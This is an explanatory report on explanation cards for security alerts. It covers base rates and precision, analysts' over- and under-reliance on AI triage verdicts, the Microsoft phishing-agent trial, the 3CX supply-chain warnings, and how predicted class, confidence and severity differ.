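# Alert explanation cards for security analysts: contents, calibrated confidence and limitation statements

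## Security alerts, the people who judge them, and what an explanation card is

An alert explanation card is a short panel that accompanies one security alert. It shows an analyst an automated detector's finding about some activity on a computer or network, how likely that finding is to be correct, the records it is based on, and what those records could not show. The analyst works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. An organisation may staff its own SOC or hire an outside firm, known as a managed security service provider.

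### From event to decision

Computers and network equipment keep records as they run, such as who signed in, which program started and which outside address a machine contacted. Security staff call these records telemetry. A detector searches them for signs of attack and issues an alert when it finds some. Many security operations centers (SOCs) gather the records and alerts in a security information and event management system (SIEM), which converts everything to a common format and looks for combinations across sources. A firewall warning and an odd sign-in on the same machine can then produce one notice instead of two. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) calls that combined notice an alarm and keeps "alert" for the output of a single tool. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues,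 2026) uses "alert" for both, and the difference rarely matters to the person handling the notice.

SOC analysts usually work in tiers. In the scheme Ndichu and colleagues describe, Tier 1 analysts make the first decision on each alert (triage), Tier 2 analysts investigate the incidents that reach them, and Tier 3 analysts examine evidence in depth and look for attackers that no alert has revealed (threat hunting). The division varies; *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), for example, places threat hunting in Tier 2. Both schemes put triage in Tier 1, where analysts would use an explanation card most.

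Analysts spend much of triage looking up information. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on fourteen months of fieldwork in a university SOC, where two of the researchers took regular Tier 1 shifts. For a typical alert, an analyst looked up the reputation of the outside address, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, found out which device held that machine's network address at the time, and traced the device to its owner. Each lookup needed the result of the one before. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting, and only a small fraction of the time judging alerts. Three analysts there estimated that an ordinary ticket took 8 to 20 minutes of manual work, which agrees with the 10 to 20 minutes that *SherAgent* (2026) gives for a single high-severity alert.

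The analyst then either closes the alert, with a written reason, or escalates it to a more senior colleague or to the customer. A needless escalation wastes someone's time, but a wrongly closed alert can leave an attacker inside the network. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A newly installed tool had detected the malware and a SOC in Bangalore had escalated the alert, but the SOC in Minneapolis took no action. Incentives can also push analysts either way. Some SOCs judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, while analysts at service providers told the Oxford researchers that they pass on doubtful alerts to be on the safe side.

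### Three kinds of detector

The oldest kind of detector is a rule, a condition that a person writes in advance. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examines a network rule that fires on a particular user agent, the text with which a program identifies itself to a web server. Some malware uses that text, but so does some legitimate software, and a single copy of that software triggers an alert with every web request it makes. According to the study, the rule's writer probably accepted these false alerts in exchange for wider coverage.

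A trained classifier learns its criteria from labelled examples instead. Ndichu and colleagues describe classifiers that learn from analysts' past triage decisions, using inputs such as the alert's type, its severity and the hour of day. A classifier typically outputs a score between 0 and 1.

Language-model agents are the newest kind. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a system in which a language model selects queries to run against the logs, and a further step summarises the results and produces a confidence figure between 0 and 1. The model generates this figure as text, guided by instructions and examples in its prompt. On an analyst's screen, the figure may look the same as a classifier's score, though it is produced very differently. A written rule may give no probability at all.

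### Precision, recall and base rate

Three quantities describe how far analysts can trust any of these detectors. Precision is the share of the detector's alerts that are malicious. Recall is the share of malicious cases that it catches. The base rate is the share of all cases that are malicious, regardless of the detector's score, and it affects precision far more than most people expect.

A hypothetical detector catches 90% of malicious cases and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. Its developers test it on 1,000 cases, half of them malicious. A SOC then runs it on 1,000 live cases, 2% of them malicious.

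| | Test data | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cases | 500 | 20 |
| Malicious cases flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Benign cases | 500 | 980 |
| Benign cases flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Recall | 450 of 500 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Precision | 450 of 475 (95%) | 18 of 67 (27%) |

The detector is the same in both columns. In live use there are 49 benign cases for every malicious one, so even a small error rate on benign cases produces more alerts than the attacks do. An analyst who knew only the test result would expect 19 in 20 alerts to be real, but roughly one in four would be.

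Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection more than two decades ago, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) uses it to explain why noise in the alert queue is structural rather than the result of badly written rules. The same paper cites Yang and colleagues, who studied a working SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of them, or 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks. At ten minutes per alert, even the quietest day would take 4,000 hours to triage. (Strictly, 0.01% is the combined precision of that SOC's detectors. It becomes the base rate for a further detector, such as a language-model agent, that scores the alerts one by one.) These numbers come from a single large organisation and others will differ, but no SOC can read a queue of that size carefully. A survey by the vendor Dropzone AI, reported in Kelly's *Security leaders are embracing AI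 in the SOC* (2026), puts the share of alerts that are never investigated at 55%, though Dropzone has a commercial interest in that number.

### False alarms, benign triggers and alerts without reasons

In the Oxford study, Alahmadi and colleagues examined what analysts think of this stream of alerts. They surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 in seven SOCs (five in the United Kingdom, one in Bulgaria and one in India). The "99%" in the study's title comes from a lead analyst's remark and is an impression rather than a count. Survey respondents who gave figures differed widely. One found a single real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

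Such estimates may vary because interviewees used "false positive" for two different things. A false alarm is an alert with no real security event behind it. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matched its pattern, but on activity that is legitimate in that organisation. One manager described a rule that detects outdated versions of Java. The rule works as intended, but it floods the queue because many companies knowingly keep old versions running. Interviewees attributed most of the noise to benign triggers. The measurement by Yang and colleagues is consistent with this, as 49% of the alerts they observed were correct matches on activity with a business justification.

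The line between false alarms and benign triggers is not always sharp. One customer sold a product that its own systems called a "drop table", and every sale matched a rule against a database attack that uses the same two words. Alahmadi and colleagues discuss the case under benign triggers, since the rule did match the text it was written to detect, although one could equally call it a poor rule. The distinction is still useful because better engineering can reduce false alarms, while dealing with a benign trigger requires knowledge of the organisation that the detector's maker seldom has.

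Interviewees also complained about alerts that came without a reason. Commercial tools often provided only a one-sentence description and no access to the underlying logic. One incident responder said he could not respect an event "if you don't tell me the reason you fire". Analysts then had to inspect the raw network traffic to find out what had triggered the alert, and encryption can make that impossible.

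From these complaints Alahmadi and colleagues derived five properties of a useful alert:

- **Reliable:** the detector relies on features that neither change from week to week nor cover too much, and its evaluators count false alarms and benign triggers separately.
- **Explainable:** a person without training in AI can follow the reason and judge when to rely on it.
- **Analytical:** the tool supports the questions that analysts ask in an investigation, such as whether the activity is still going on.
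- **Contextual:** the alert takes account of the network and the business, down to working hours. One SOC had puzzled over a customer's missing Friday traffic before it thought of the local weekend.
- **Transferable:** the detector adapts to the organisation that uses it.

The researchers did not build or test a tool with these properties, so the list records what a small and mostly British group of practitioners wanted. A card can help with the explanation and some of the context, and it can show how unreliable a detector is, but it cannot make the detector reliable.

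### What has changed since 2022

The Oxford study is now partly out of date. Only two of its 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow. The samples and questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but use has almost certainly grown.

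Security tools that use language models still lack local knowledge. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, and one described a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts used a language-model agent on 108 tickets. It marked 40 of the alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule about a tunnelling service that students commonly use, for which the agent lacked what the researchers call "a base rate that lives in the analyst's head".

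Across all 108 tickets, the analysts kept at least part of the agent's text on 91% but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the analysts chose which tickets to bring and had seen the agent's reasoning before they decided. The gap suggests that analysts want the evidence even when they mean to reach their own conclusion. The main worry has also shifted. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees rated over-reliance on the model's output (overtrust) as the highest risk, and one security chief described the shift as "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks".

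### What makes something an explanation card

An explanation card is a short panel, attached to one alert, that states the verdict, its confidence, its basis and its limits. Every entry concerns that one verdict, which is the simplest way to tell the card from several documents with similar information.

A model card describes a model in general. Okta's *Auth0 Security AI Agent Model Card*, last updated in June 2026, covers a beta product that helps administrators of a sign-in service investigate anomalies. It lists the attacks the product handles, credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords in bulk) and brute force, and warns that the product misses slow attacks because they do not trigger the rate limits that detection depends on. It also says the product needs at least 28 days of daily records and 72 hours of hourly ones. This helps someone decide whether to adopt the product. An explanation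 card for a single verdict would have to state whether the administrator's own system had 28 days of records at the time and which of the five listed language models produced the answer, because the model card provides neither.

A severity rating ranks how urgent or harmful the activity would be, which is separate from how likely the verdict is to be true. Elastic's ready-made detection rule *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity with High Confidence* has a severity of "low" and a risk score of 21, so an analyst could reasonably wonder whether to act on the stated confidence or the low severity.

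A full investigation report comes at the end of the process. According to the checklist in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), it should establish the root cause, the role of the affected device, the content of the communication and any related alerts around the same time. A card has to be ready at triage, before the investigation begins, when most of this is still unknown.

Charts of feature weights come closest to a card because they concern a single alert. The dashboard in *ContextBuddy* (2025) uses Shapley values, a method of dividing a model's output among its inputs, to show how far features such as flow duration pushed an alert towards each possible class. Such a chart covers only the inputs that the model received, so if the detector had no records from the computer itself, the chart will not show that they were missing.

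### The FIN-207 alert without a card

An invented alert makes the gap concrete. Command-and-control beaconing is the regular contact that malware on a compromised machine makes with the attacker's server to collect instructions. A Tier 1 analyst opens the queue and finds this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Alert | Command-and-control beaconing |
| Host | Workstation FIN-207 |
| Activity | Connections to the same outside address every 60 seconds |
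| Score | 0.97 |

The analyst has to close or escalate it, and the entry leaves a good deal open:

- Does "beaconing" describe only the rhythm of the connections, or does it also assert that malware is making them?
- Does 0.97 mean that 97 in 100 alerts like this one turn out to be attacks?
- Which records did the detector use, and how far back do they go?
- Which version of the detector produced the verdict?
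- What in the records led to it? Plenty of legitimate software also contacts a server once a minute.
- What could the detector not check?

The people who run the detector could immediately answer several of these questions. The detector used 24 hours of firewall flow records and domain-name lookup (DNS) logs, and it had no records from FIN-207 itself that would identify the program behind the connections. Its developers tested it on data that were half malicious, but only 2% of the cases it scores in live use are malicious. The analyst is given none of this information and sees only a grave label and a number close to 1.

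## When analysts trust a verdict too much or too little

An analyst who sees only "command-and-control beaconing" and a score of 0.97 for workstation FIN-207 may immediately disconnect the machine from the network when a routine update service is making the connections. Or the analyst may close the alert because most alerts of this kind have proved harmless, when malware caused this one. Neither mistake alone shows that the analyst misjudged how much to trust the detector, because even sensible reliance on it sometimes leads to a wrong decision, and careless reliance sometimes leads to a right one.

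### Measuring reliance by what analysts do

Analysts overtrust a verdict when they rely on it more than its reliability and the consequences of an error justify, and undertrust it when they disregard a verdict they should have acted on. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises human-factors research in which appropriate reliance requires trust to match the aid's actual reliability. Researchers in this field call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", and often attribute disuse to false alarms. Automation bias is a narrower term, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it.

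These terms describe conduct over many cases, so a researcher has to know what analysts do when the verdict is right and when it is wrong. Analysts' own reports of how much they trust the tool are a poor substitute. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts grew more comfortable trusting the agent's output the more they shaped its behaviour with their own instructions. The agent may have become better suited to their work, or the analysts may have shown the "customisation bias" that Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) describe in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, in which people over-trust a system because they mistake its output for their own knowledge. The researchers planted no errors for the analysts to catch, so the fieldwork cannot separate the two explanations.

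A stricter method records a person's judgement before and after the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate shown. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct first judgement for wrong advice, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent.

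The same line of research has a measure for how far advice moves someone, the weight of advice:

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate. Suppose an analyst first puts the chance that FIN-207 is infected at 10%, reads the score of 0.97 as a 97% probability, and settles on 50%. The weight is 40/87, or about 0.46, where 0 would mean ignoring the score and 1 adopting it. People move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, so this analyst gave the detector more weight than is typical. The formula does not show whether that weight was right, but here it was probably too high, because the 0.97 reflects test data that were half malicious.

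### Wrong warnings and missed attacks

Studies of automation bias usually distinguish errors of commission, in which people accept incorrect output, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. This distinction is hard to apply in a SOC because many triage tools also issue explicit "benign" verdicts. When an analyst accepts a wrong "benign" verdict and misses an attack, the error fits both categories.

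A verdict that wrongly calls an alert harmless is harder to recover from than a wrong warning. After a wrong warning, someone is looking at the evidence and may discover the mistake, whereas a wrongly closed case normally gets no further attention. There is also some evidence that analysts scrutinize wrong reassurance less.

Part of that evidence comes from language models in the analyst's position. Liu and Gao gave eleven model configurations pairs of vulnerable and repaired computer functions, along with notes from a code-analysis tool, some of which the researchers had fabricated. False assurances that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it, because the models looked for the check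 and found it. The study tested models rather than people, and the task was code review, but the result matters for triage because a language-model agent that reads another tool's mistaken "clean" result may accept it before an analyst sees any verdict.

### The Microsoft phishing trial

The most direct evidence on human analysts comes from a randomised trial. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that judges whether emails reported by employees are malicious. The participants were 167 external security analysts, 123 of whom had at least a year's experience. Each triaged 25 emails, calling every one either malicious or not malicious, with no chance to go back. Bono assigned them at random to three arms:

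- **Control (52 analysts):** emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Informed (56 analysts; "Aware" in the paper):** emails that the agent had labelled malicious came first. Analysts saw the verdict on the main screen and could open a short rationale. Bono also told them that the agent's malicious verdicts were about 80% correct and its benign verdicts about 95% correct.
- **Blind (59 analysts):** the same order as the informed arm, but with no verdicts, rationales or mention of AI.

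The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 real emails from which Bono drew the queues, so Bono created mistakes by reversing the verdict on some emails and substituting a rationale to match. For example, a malicious email impersonating Microsoft 365 received the rationale that the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each queue contained five malicious verdicts, four of them correct, and 20 benign verdicts, 19 of them correct. The informed analysts had been told these accuracy rates.

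The analysts earned four points for each attack they identified and one for each harmless email, and their pay depended on both accuracy and speed. The table compares the informed and control arms on the same kinds of email. Analysts in the control arm never saw the agent's verdict.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's decision | Informed | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
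| Malicious, wrong | Malicious (false alarm) | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Benign, correct | Not malicious | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Benign, wrong | Not malicious (missed attack) | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

The informed analysts missed far more of the attacks labelled benign. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the percentages mean that about 26 of 56 people missed it in the informed arm and about 9 of 52 in the control arm. The numbers are small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

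The informed and control arms did not differ significantly on wrongly flagged emails, and Bono concludes that analysts were not accepting the agent's verdicts of "malicious" without checking them. The informed arm also spent 53% longer on each malicious email than the control arm, which supports this conclusion. But the trial was too small to show that false warnings have no effect. Each person saw only one wrongly flagged email, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points fewer false alarms to 25 points more.

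There are other reasons to be cautious about the trial. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and the paper recommends a way of using the product. The planted errors were on emails that the real agent had judged correctly. Genuine errors probably fall on harder emails, which unaided analysts might also miss more often. The substituted rationales were generic, and a rationale that the agent wrote for its own mistake could be easier to recognize as wrong or more persuasive.

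The order of the queue might also explain some of the additional misses. Analysts in the control arm could meet the mislabelled attack anywhere in the queue, but informed analysts always met it between the sixth and the twenty-fifth email, after all the flagged ones. By then they might have been tired or thought the attacks were over. The blind arm had the same order without the labels and could have settled whether order mattered, but Bono's published comparison of error types leaves it out.

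### What the additional misses cost

Agreeing with benign verdicts also had a benefit. Analysts in the control arm wrongly called 35% of the correctly labelled harmless emails malicious, against 14% in the informed arm. Applied to the 20 emails in each queue that the agent labelled benign, the percentages give these expected errors:

| Per queue | Control | Informed | Closed without review |
|---|---|---|---|
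| False alarms among 19 harmless emails | 6.65 | 2.66 | 0 |
| Misses of the one attack | 0.17 | 0.46 | 1 |

The informed arm had 3.99 fewer false alarms and 0.29 more misses than the control arm, or about 14 fewer false alarms for each additional miss. It therefore did better on these emails only if a missed attack does less harm than about 14 false alarms. This break-even point is rough, because the statistical uncertainty about the misses alone puts it anywhere from about 9 to 32.

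It also depends on how often the agent's benign verdicts are wrong. If *e* is the share of benign verdicts that conceal an attack, and analysts behave as they did in the trial, the break-even ratio is

0.21(1 − *e*) / 0.29*e*

where 0.21 is the fall in the false-alarm rate and 0.29 the rise in the miss rate. With one wrong verdict in 20 the result is about 14. With one in 100 it rises to about 72, because analysts meet more harmless emails for every attack they might miss. Whether a given analyst relies too much on benign verdicts therefore cannot be settled without an estimate of the detector's error rate.

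The last column describes how the product worked at the time of the trial. It closed emails it judged benign without showing them to an analyst, and Bono recommends keeping this arrangement because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. The headline result of 6.5 times as many attacks identified per minute of analyst time assumes that these emails are closed automatically and that the agent makes no errors. With the planted error rates and one email in five malicious, the gain was about threefold. Most of that gain came from the shorter queue rather than from the verdicts and explanations.

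The trial's own numbers leave the recommendation open to question. The informed analysts still caught 54% of the mislabelled attacks, whereas automatic closing would catch none. Automatic closing would avoid a further 2.66 false alarms but miss 0.54 more attacks, so it is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than about five false alarms. This comparison leaves out the time saved by not reading 20 emails, which could outweigh the extra misses in a large SOC. But an organisation that fears a missed attack much more than a wasted investigation has reason to keep some human review, even by analysts who tend to agree with the agent.

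### Harmful overtrust or sensible use

The misses in the informed arm look like a clear case of overtrust. Unaided analysts caught 83% of these attacks, and the label evidently led many people to pass over evidence they would otherwise have acted on. In a real SOC, one of those emails could have started an intrusion.

Yet the informed analysts knew that only about one benign verdict in 20 was wrong, so they had good reason to treat the label as evidence and demand stronger signs of an attack before contradicting it. Signal detection theory separately measures how well people can tell attacks from harmless emails and how much evidence they require before calling an email an attack. Its usual measure of ability, d′, is 0 for guessing. On these emails it was about 1.3 for the control arm and 1.2 for the informed arm, so the two arms were about equally good at telling the emails apart. The informed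 analysts mainly required more evidence, though pooled percentages are not enough to rule out that some of them simply stopped reading.

The payment rule supports the same conclusion. With four points for an attack and one for a harmless email, the informed arm gained almost three points per queue on the emails labelled benign, and accepting the label quickly also helped with speed. The analysts did roughly what Bono had paid them to do. If the agent were wrong as often as in the trial, the same behaviour would be overtrust in a SOC where a missed attack does as much harm as 100 false alarms.

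The misses happened even though the accuracy figures Bono gave the analysts were correct. An accurate figure of 95% may even encourage misses, since it gives analysts a good reason to look less closely. An explanation card can give an accurate probability, but the analyst also needs to know how much harm a miss would do.

### Expertise, effort and habit

Automation bias may be weaker among specialists doing their own work. Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies of AI assistance in data analysis and found nine that reported automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, or gave specialists a task outside their usual job. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their work. The comparison is suggestive, but the studies also differed in other ways. Several of those that found bias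 asked participants to predict future events, which is harder.

The Microsoft trial fits this pattern only in part. Its participants were professional analysts doing a familiar kind of task, and the effect was still large. But they were judging another company's email, had no colleagues to ask, and were paid in a way that rewarded speed. The 28 pathologists also did work close to their own, and they still abandoned some correct judgements. But Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced participants, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, depended less on the AI. Expertise seems to reduce automation bias without removing it.

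The effort of checking also matters. In an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. In a SOC, checking a benign verdict can mean repeating the lookups that the tool was supposed to replace. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts used the agent's results more when it presented easily verifiable evidence, and the researchers eventually had it capture a screenshot of each lookup page. The screenshots make checking easier, but the study did not measure whether analysts caught more errors as a result.

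Practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues rated overtrust as a higher risk than hallucination (invented or inaccurate output), bias, model drift or data leakage. Most of them blamed overtrust on people more than on the technology. They mentioned inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion, explanations that sound coherent even when they are wrong, and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine shares the decision. One SOC manager said that when the tool works well, people start skipping reviews because it is easier, and eventually the model is making decisions that nobody noticed they had handed over.

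The ranking reflects opinions about a list of risks that the researchers supplied. Interviewees may also have overstated how carefully they check, although a few admitted that they do not always do so. The ranking shows that the people closest to the work consider overtrust a serious danger, but it does not measure how often overtrust causes a missed attack.

Measures meant to reduce over-reliance or missed attacks can lead analysts to trust verdicts too little. *ContextBuddy* cites research in which delaying the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance but could lead analysts, especially experienced ones, to rely on it too little. Most of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to a human. This reduces missed attacks only if analysts keep taking the warnings seriously.

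### The 3CX warnings

In March 2023 many people did not trust correct alerts about the desktop app from 3CX, which makes software for phone calls over the internet. Attackers linked to North Korea had broken into 3CX's build system and put malicious code into the app, and customers received it as an ordinary software update. SentinelOne, whose security product monitors how programs behave, recorded a spike in detections of the app from 22 March and quarantined it by default.

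The same day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether others were seeing the alert. Goodin (2023), in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, quotes the discussion that followed. Other customers reported identical warnings, soon decided that SentinelOne was at fault, and created exceptions so that the app could run. The following Tuesday, one customer who had done this wrote that they did not like "defaulting to trust". A 3CX support representative then joined the thread and advised customers to contact SentinelOne. About a day later, on 29 March, the security company CrowdStrike reported the attack, showing that the warnings had been correct.

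3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, gave two accounts of the delay. In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, Galea said that security products frequently flagged apps like theirs and that "we didn't take it that seriously". In an email to The Register, reproduced in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), he denied that 3CX had ignored the alerts. In both accounts, the company had checked the app on VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus engines, and none of them had flagged it. Galea told The Register that a second check a few days later gave the same result. 3CX's own incident statement begins with a report from a third party on 29 March, but the forum thread shows that its support staff already knew of the warnings.

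Customers had some reason to dismiss the warnings at the time, even though doing so looks reckless in hindsight. False alarms about such apps were common, and this app came from an established supplier. The warning was also hard to interpret. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the company's own researchers needed almost a day to work out why their product had blocked the app, while a customer complained that the block had shut down its call centre. (The account is marketing for that product, but this admission is unflattering.) Huntress, another security firm, found that part of the malware waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers, so customers who let the app run may have seen nothing that contradicted their decision.

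Still, this was undertrust. The alerts described specific behaviour, including the injection of code into other programs' memory. They reached several customers running the same new version and continued for a week. Messaging SentinelOne would have taken 3CX almost no effort compared with the damage from a compromise of software that, by Goodin's figures, had 12 million daily users. The exceptions made matters worse because each one turned one doubtful judgement into a standing instruction to ignore the app. Elastic later warned its own users not to add these alerts to exception lists.

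SentinelOne had detected what the program did when it ran, while the engines on VirusTotal had scanned the file and recognised nothing. Both results can be true for new malware, so the clean scan could not refute the alert. 3CX gave the alert too little weight largely because it trusted the scan too much. An analyst who looks up the outside address that FIN-207 keeps contacting, finds nothing against it and closes the alert would make the same mistake, because a clean reputation does not show which program on the workstation is making the connections.

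## What the predicted class says and does not say

The predicted class is the category a detector assigned to the activity behind an alert, such as "phishing", "port scan" or "benign". For workstation FIN-207, it is "command-and-control beaconing". The detector only picked the best match from a list its developers had fixed in advance, though an analyst may mistake the label for a finding.

### A choice from a fixed list

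A written rule has a list of one: its author chose the label, and every match receives it. A trained classifier compares several classes. It computes a raw score *z* for each and usually converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

*p*(class *k*) = exp(*z* of class *k*) / sum of exp(*z*) over all classes

If the classes are command and control, data theft and benign, and their raw scores are 6, 3 and 2, the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities because only the differences between scores matter. The probabilities must also add up to 100%, so the model assigns even a kind of attack that its developers never considered to one of the three classes, possibly with a high probability.

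Closed-set classification assumes that every case belongs to a class on the list. Open-set classification allows for cases that belong to none, so the detector needs a way to abstain, or answer "unknown". Developers can train it on an explicit "unknown" class if they have suitable examples. Otherwise they can set a threshold and withhold the label whenever the highest probability falls below it. The right threshold depends on how bad an abstention is compared with a wrong label. If a wrong label carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of λ, choosing a class with probability *p* has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the detector should abstain when *p* is below 1 − λ. A SOC that considers an abstention half as bad as a wrong label would set the threshold at 0.5.

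Withholding a label when its probability is low works only if the probabilities are reliable for unfamiliar activity, and often they are not. Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, trained a small neural network on public collections of network traffic, leaving out one family of attacks at a time, and tested it on the missing family. On the UNSW-NB15 collection, with a threshold of 0.5, the network abstained on an average of 37.5% of the unfamiliar flows and labelled 55% as some other attack. At 0.99 it abstained on 97%, though such a strict threshold would probably withhold many correct labels too.

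The network almost never abstained on the CIC-IDS2017 collection at a threshold of 0.5. It labelled an average of 94.5% of the unfamiliar attacks as normal traffic, usually with near-certainty, and raising the threshold to 0.99 made it abstain on only 18%. Two of the seven attack families had five or fewer test flows, but the same failure occurred in the larger families. A single connection from a port scan looks like any other connection, and the scan becomes visible only across many of them. The network judged each flow separately, so its probabilities did not show that this context was missing.

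A trained "unknown" class did better on a collection of program files. The malware family Wacatac changed after the training period, and the model recognised only 13% of the new files, but it labelled 85% "unknown" instead of naming the wrong family. Removing the "unknown" option raised the model's benchmark score for naming families by 11 points, so developers who look only at that score have a reason to remove it. The class also mixed harmless files with rare malware, so an "unknown" label did not show whether a file was dangerous. Santillana's model has a separate output for whether something is an attack.

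An "unknown" label means that the evidence does not settle whether the activity is malicious or benign. In Ndichu and colleagues' formal model of triage, every alert is in truth one or the other, and only the analysts' labels include "no decision". A card should therefore never present "unknown" as a mild form of "benign".

### Class, confidence, severity and disposition

Alert screens often merge four things. The class is the kind of activity, and confidence is how likely that class is to be right. Severity is how bad the activity would be if the class were right. Disposition is what someone decided to do about it. Any two of them can come apart:

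| Pair | Example |
|---|---|
| Class and confidence | Two alerts carry the label "port scan". One rests on 5,000 probed ports, the other on four. |
| Class and severity | Password guessing is the same class of attack on a canteen display as on the payroll system, but losing payroll would be far worse. |
| Class and disposition | A SOC closes a scan by the company's own scanner and escalates an identical scan from an unfamiliar laptop. |
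| Confidence and severity | A scan of a public web server is almost certainly a scan and almost certainly harmless. Ransomware on the backup server may be only 5% likely but would be a disaster. |
| Confidence and disposition | The analyst closes the near-certain scan and escalates the 5% chance of ransomware. |
| Severity and disposition | Malware on a central sign-in server rates "critical", but the analyst closes the alert because it came from an approved exercise. |

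Some products combine confidence and severity in a single risk score. If a product multiplies them, a 90% chance of minor harm gets the same score as a 10% chance of harm nine times as great, although an analyst would handle the two cases differently. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined three commercial sets of detection rules as of October 2022. Only Splunk's had an explicit confidence score.

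A screen that shows both quantities can still mislead. The interface in Two Six Technologies' *Explaining Incident Report Severity Through Visual Insight* displays a "severity confidence" beside the severity score. The model picks the severity level it gives the highest confidence, so the percentage is the probability that the chosen level, such as "2", is correct. A hurried analyst could easily mistake it for the probability of an attack. Ndichu and colleagues list skimming by severity and relying too much on tools' severity scores among the ways analysts cope with a long queue, and these habits make the mistake more harmful.

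Common data formats separate the fields, but their vocabulary differs. Tenzir's *Detection Finding* documents the alert format of the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), in which "confidence" refers to the accuracy of the rule, not to the individual alert. "Disposition" is the outcome or the action a security control took, such as blocking a connection, while "verdict" records the judgement on an incident. A card can avoid the confusion by showing "Firewall action: blocked" or "Analyst decision: escalated" instead of using the label "Disposition" alone.

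### How specific the label should be

Many products take their labels from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. Its tactics are attackers' goals, such as command and control, and its techniques are methods of reaching them. Many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems.

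A specific label saves the analyst work if it is right, so the card should use the narrowest label that the evidence supports. Suppose a detector assigns 48% to command and control over web protocols and 41% to command and control over DNS. Neither is likely enough to show on its own, but both belong to the technique "Application Layer Protocol". If the two are mutually exclusive, the card can add their probabilities and show the broader label at 89%.

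A second candidate class is more useful when the two leading classes are close and call for different checks. If the 41% belonged to a software updater, a broader label would hide the question the analyst has to settle, so the card should show both classes and make clear whether they are alternatives. Virkud and colleagues found that 15.5% of the commercial rules had more than one ATT&CK technique, and one Splunk rule had six. Those labels can all be true at once, so a card should join them with "also" rather than "or". Showing a second candidate doesn't correct overconfidence. In Santillana's port-scan test, the leading class typically had a probability of 1.000, which left no probability for a second class.

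Security products often give the same threat different ATT&CK labels. Virkud and colleagues compared the labels on rules for 37 threats that at least two of the products named. For 19 of the 37, no two products shared a technique. Some disagreement is legitimate, since one piece of malware does many things and rules may detect different parts of it. But two nearly identical rules for nslookup, a Windows lookup tool, also had different labels. Elastic assigned its rule the tactic "Command and Control", while Splunk assigned "Exfiltration", the theft of data. An analyst could draw different conclusions about the attacker's aim from the same log entry. A member of MITRE's staff told the researchers that such variety might be a good thing, which is plausible for experienced analysts who read the underlying rule. A Tier 1 analyst who sees only the card needs a plain description of the behaviour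 next to the label.

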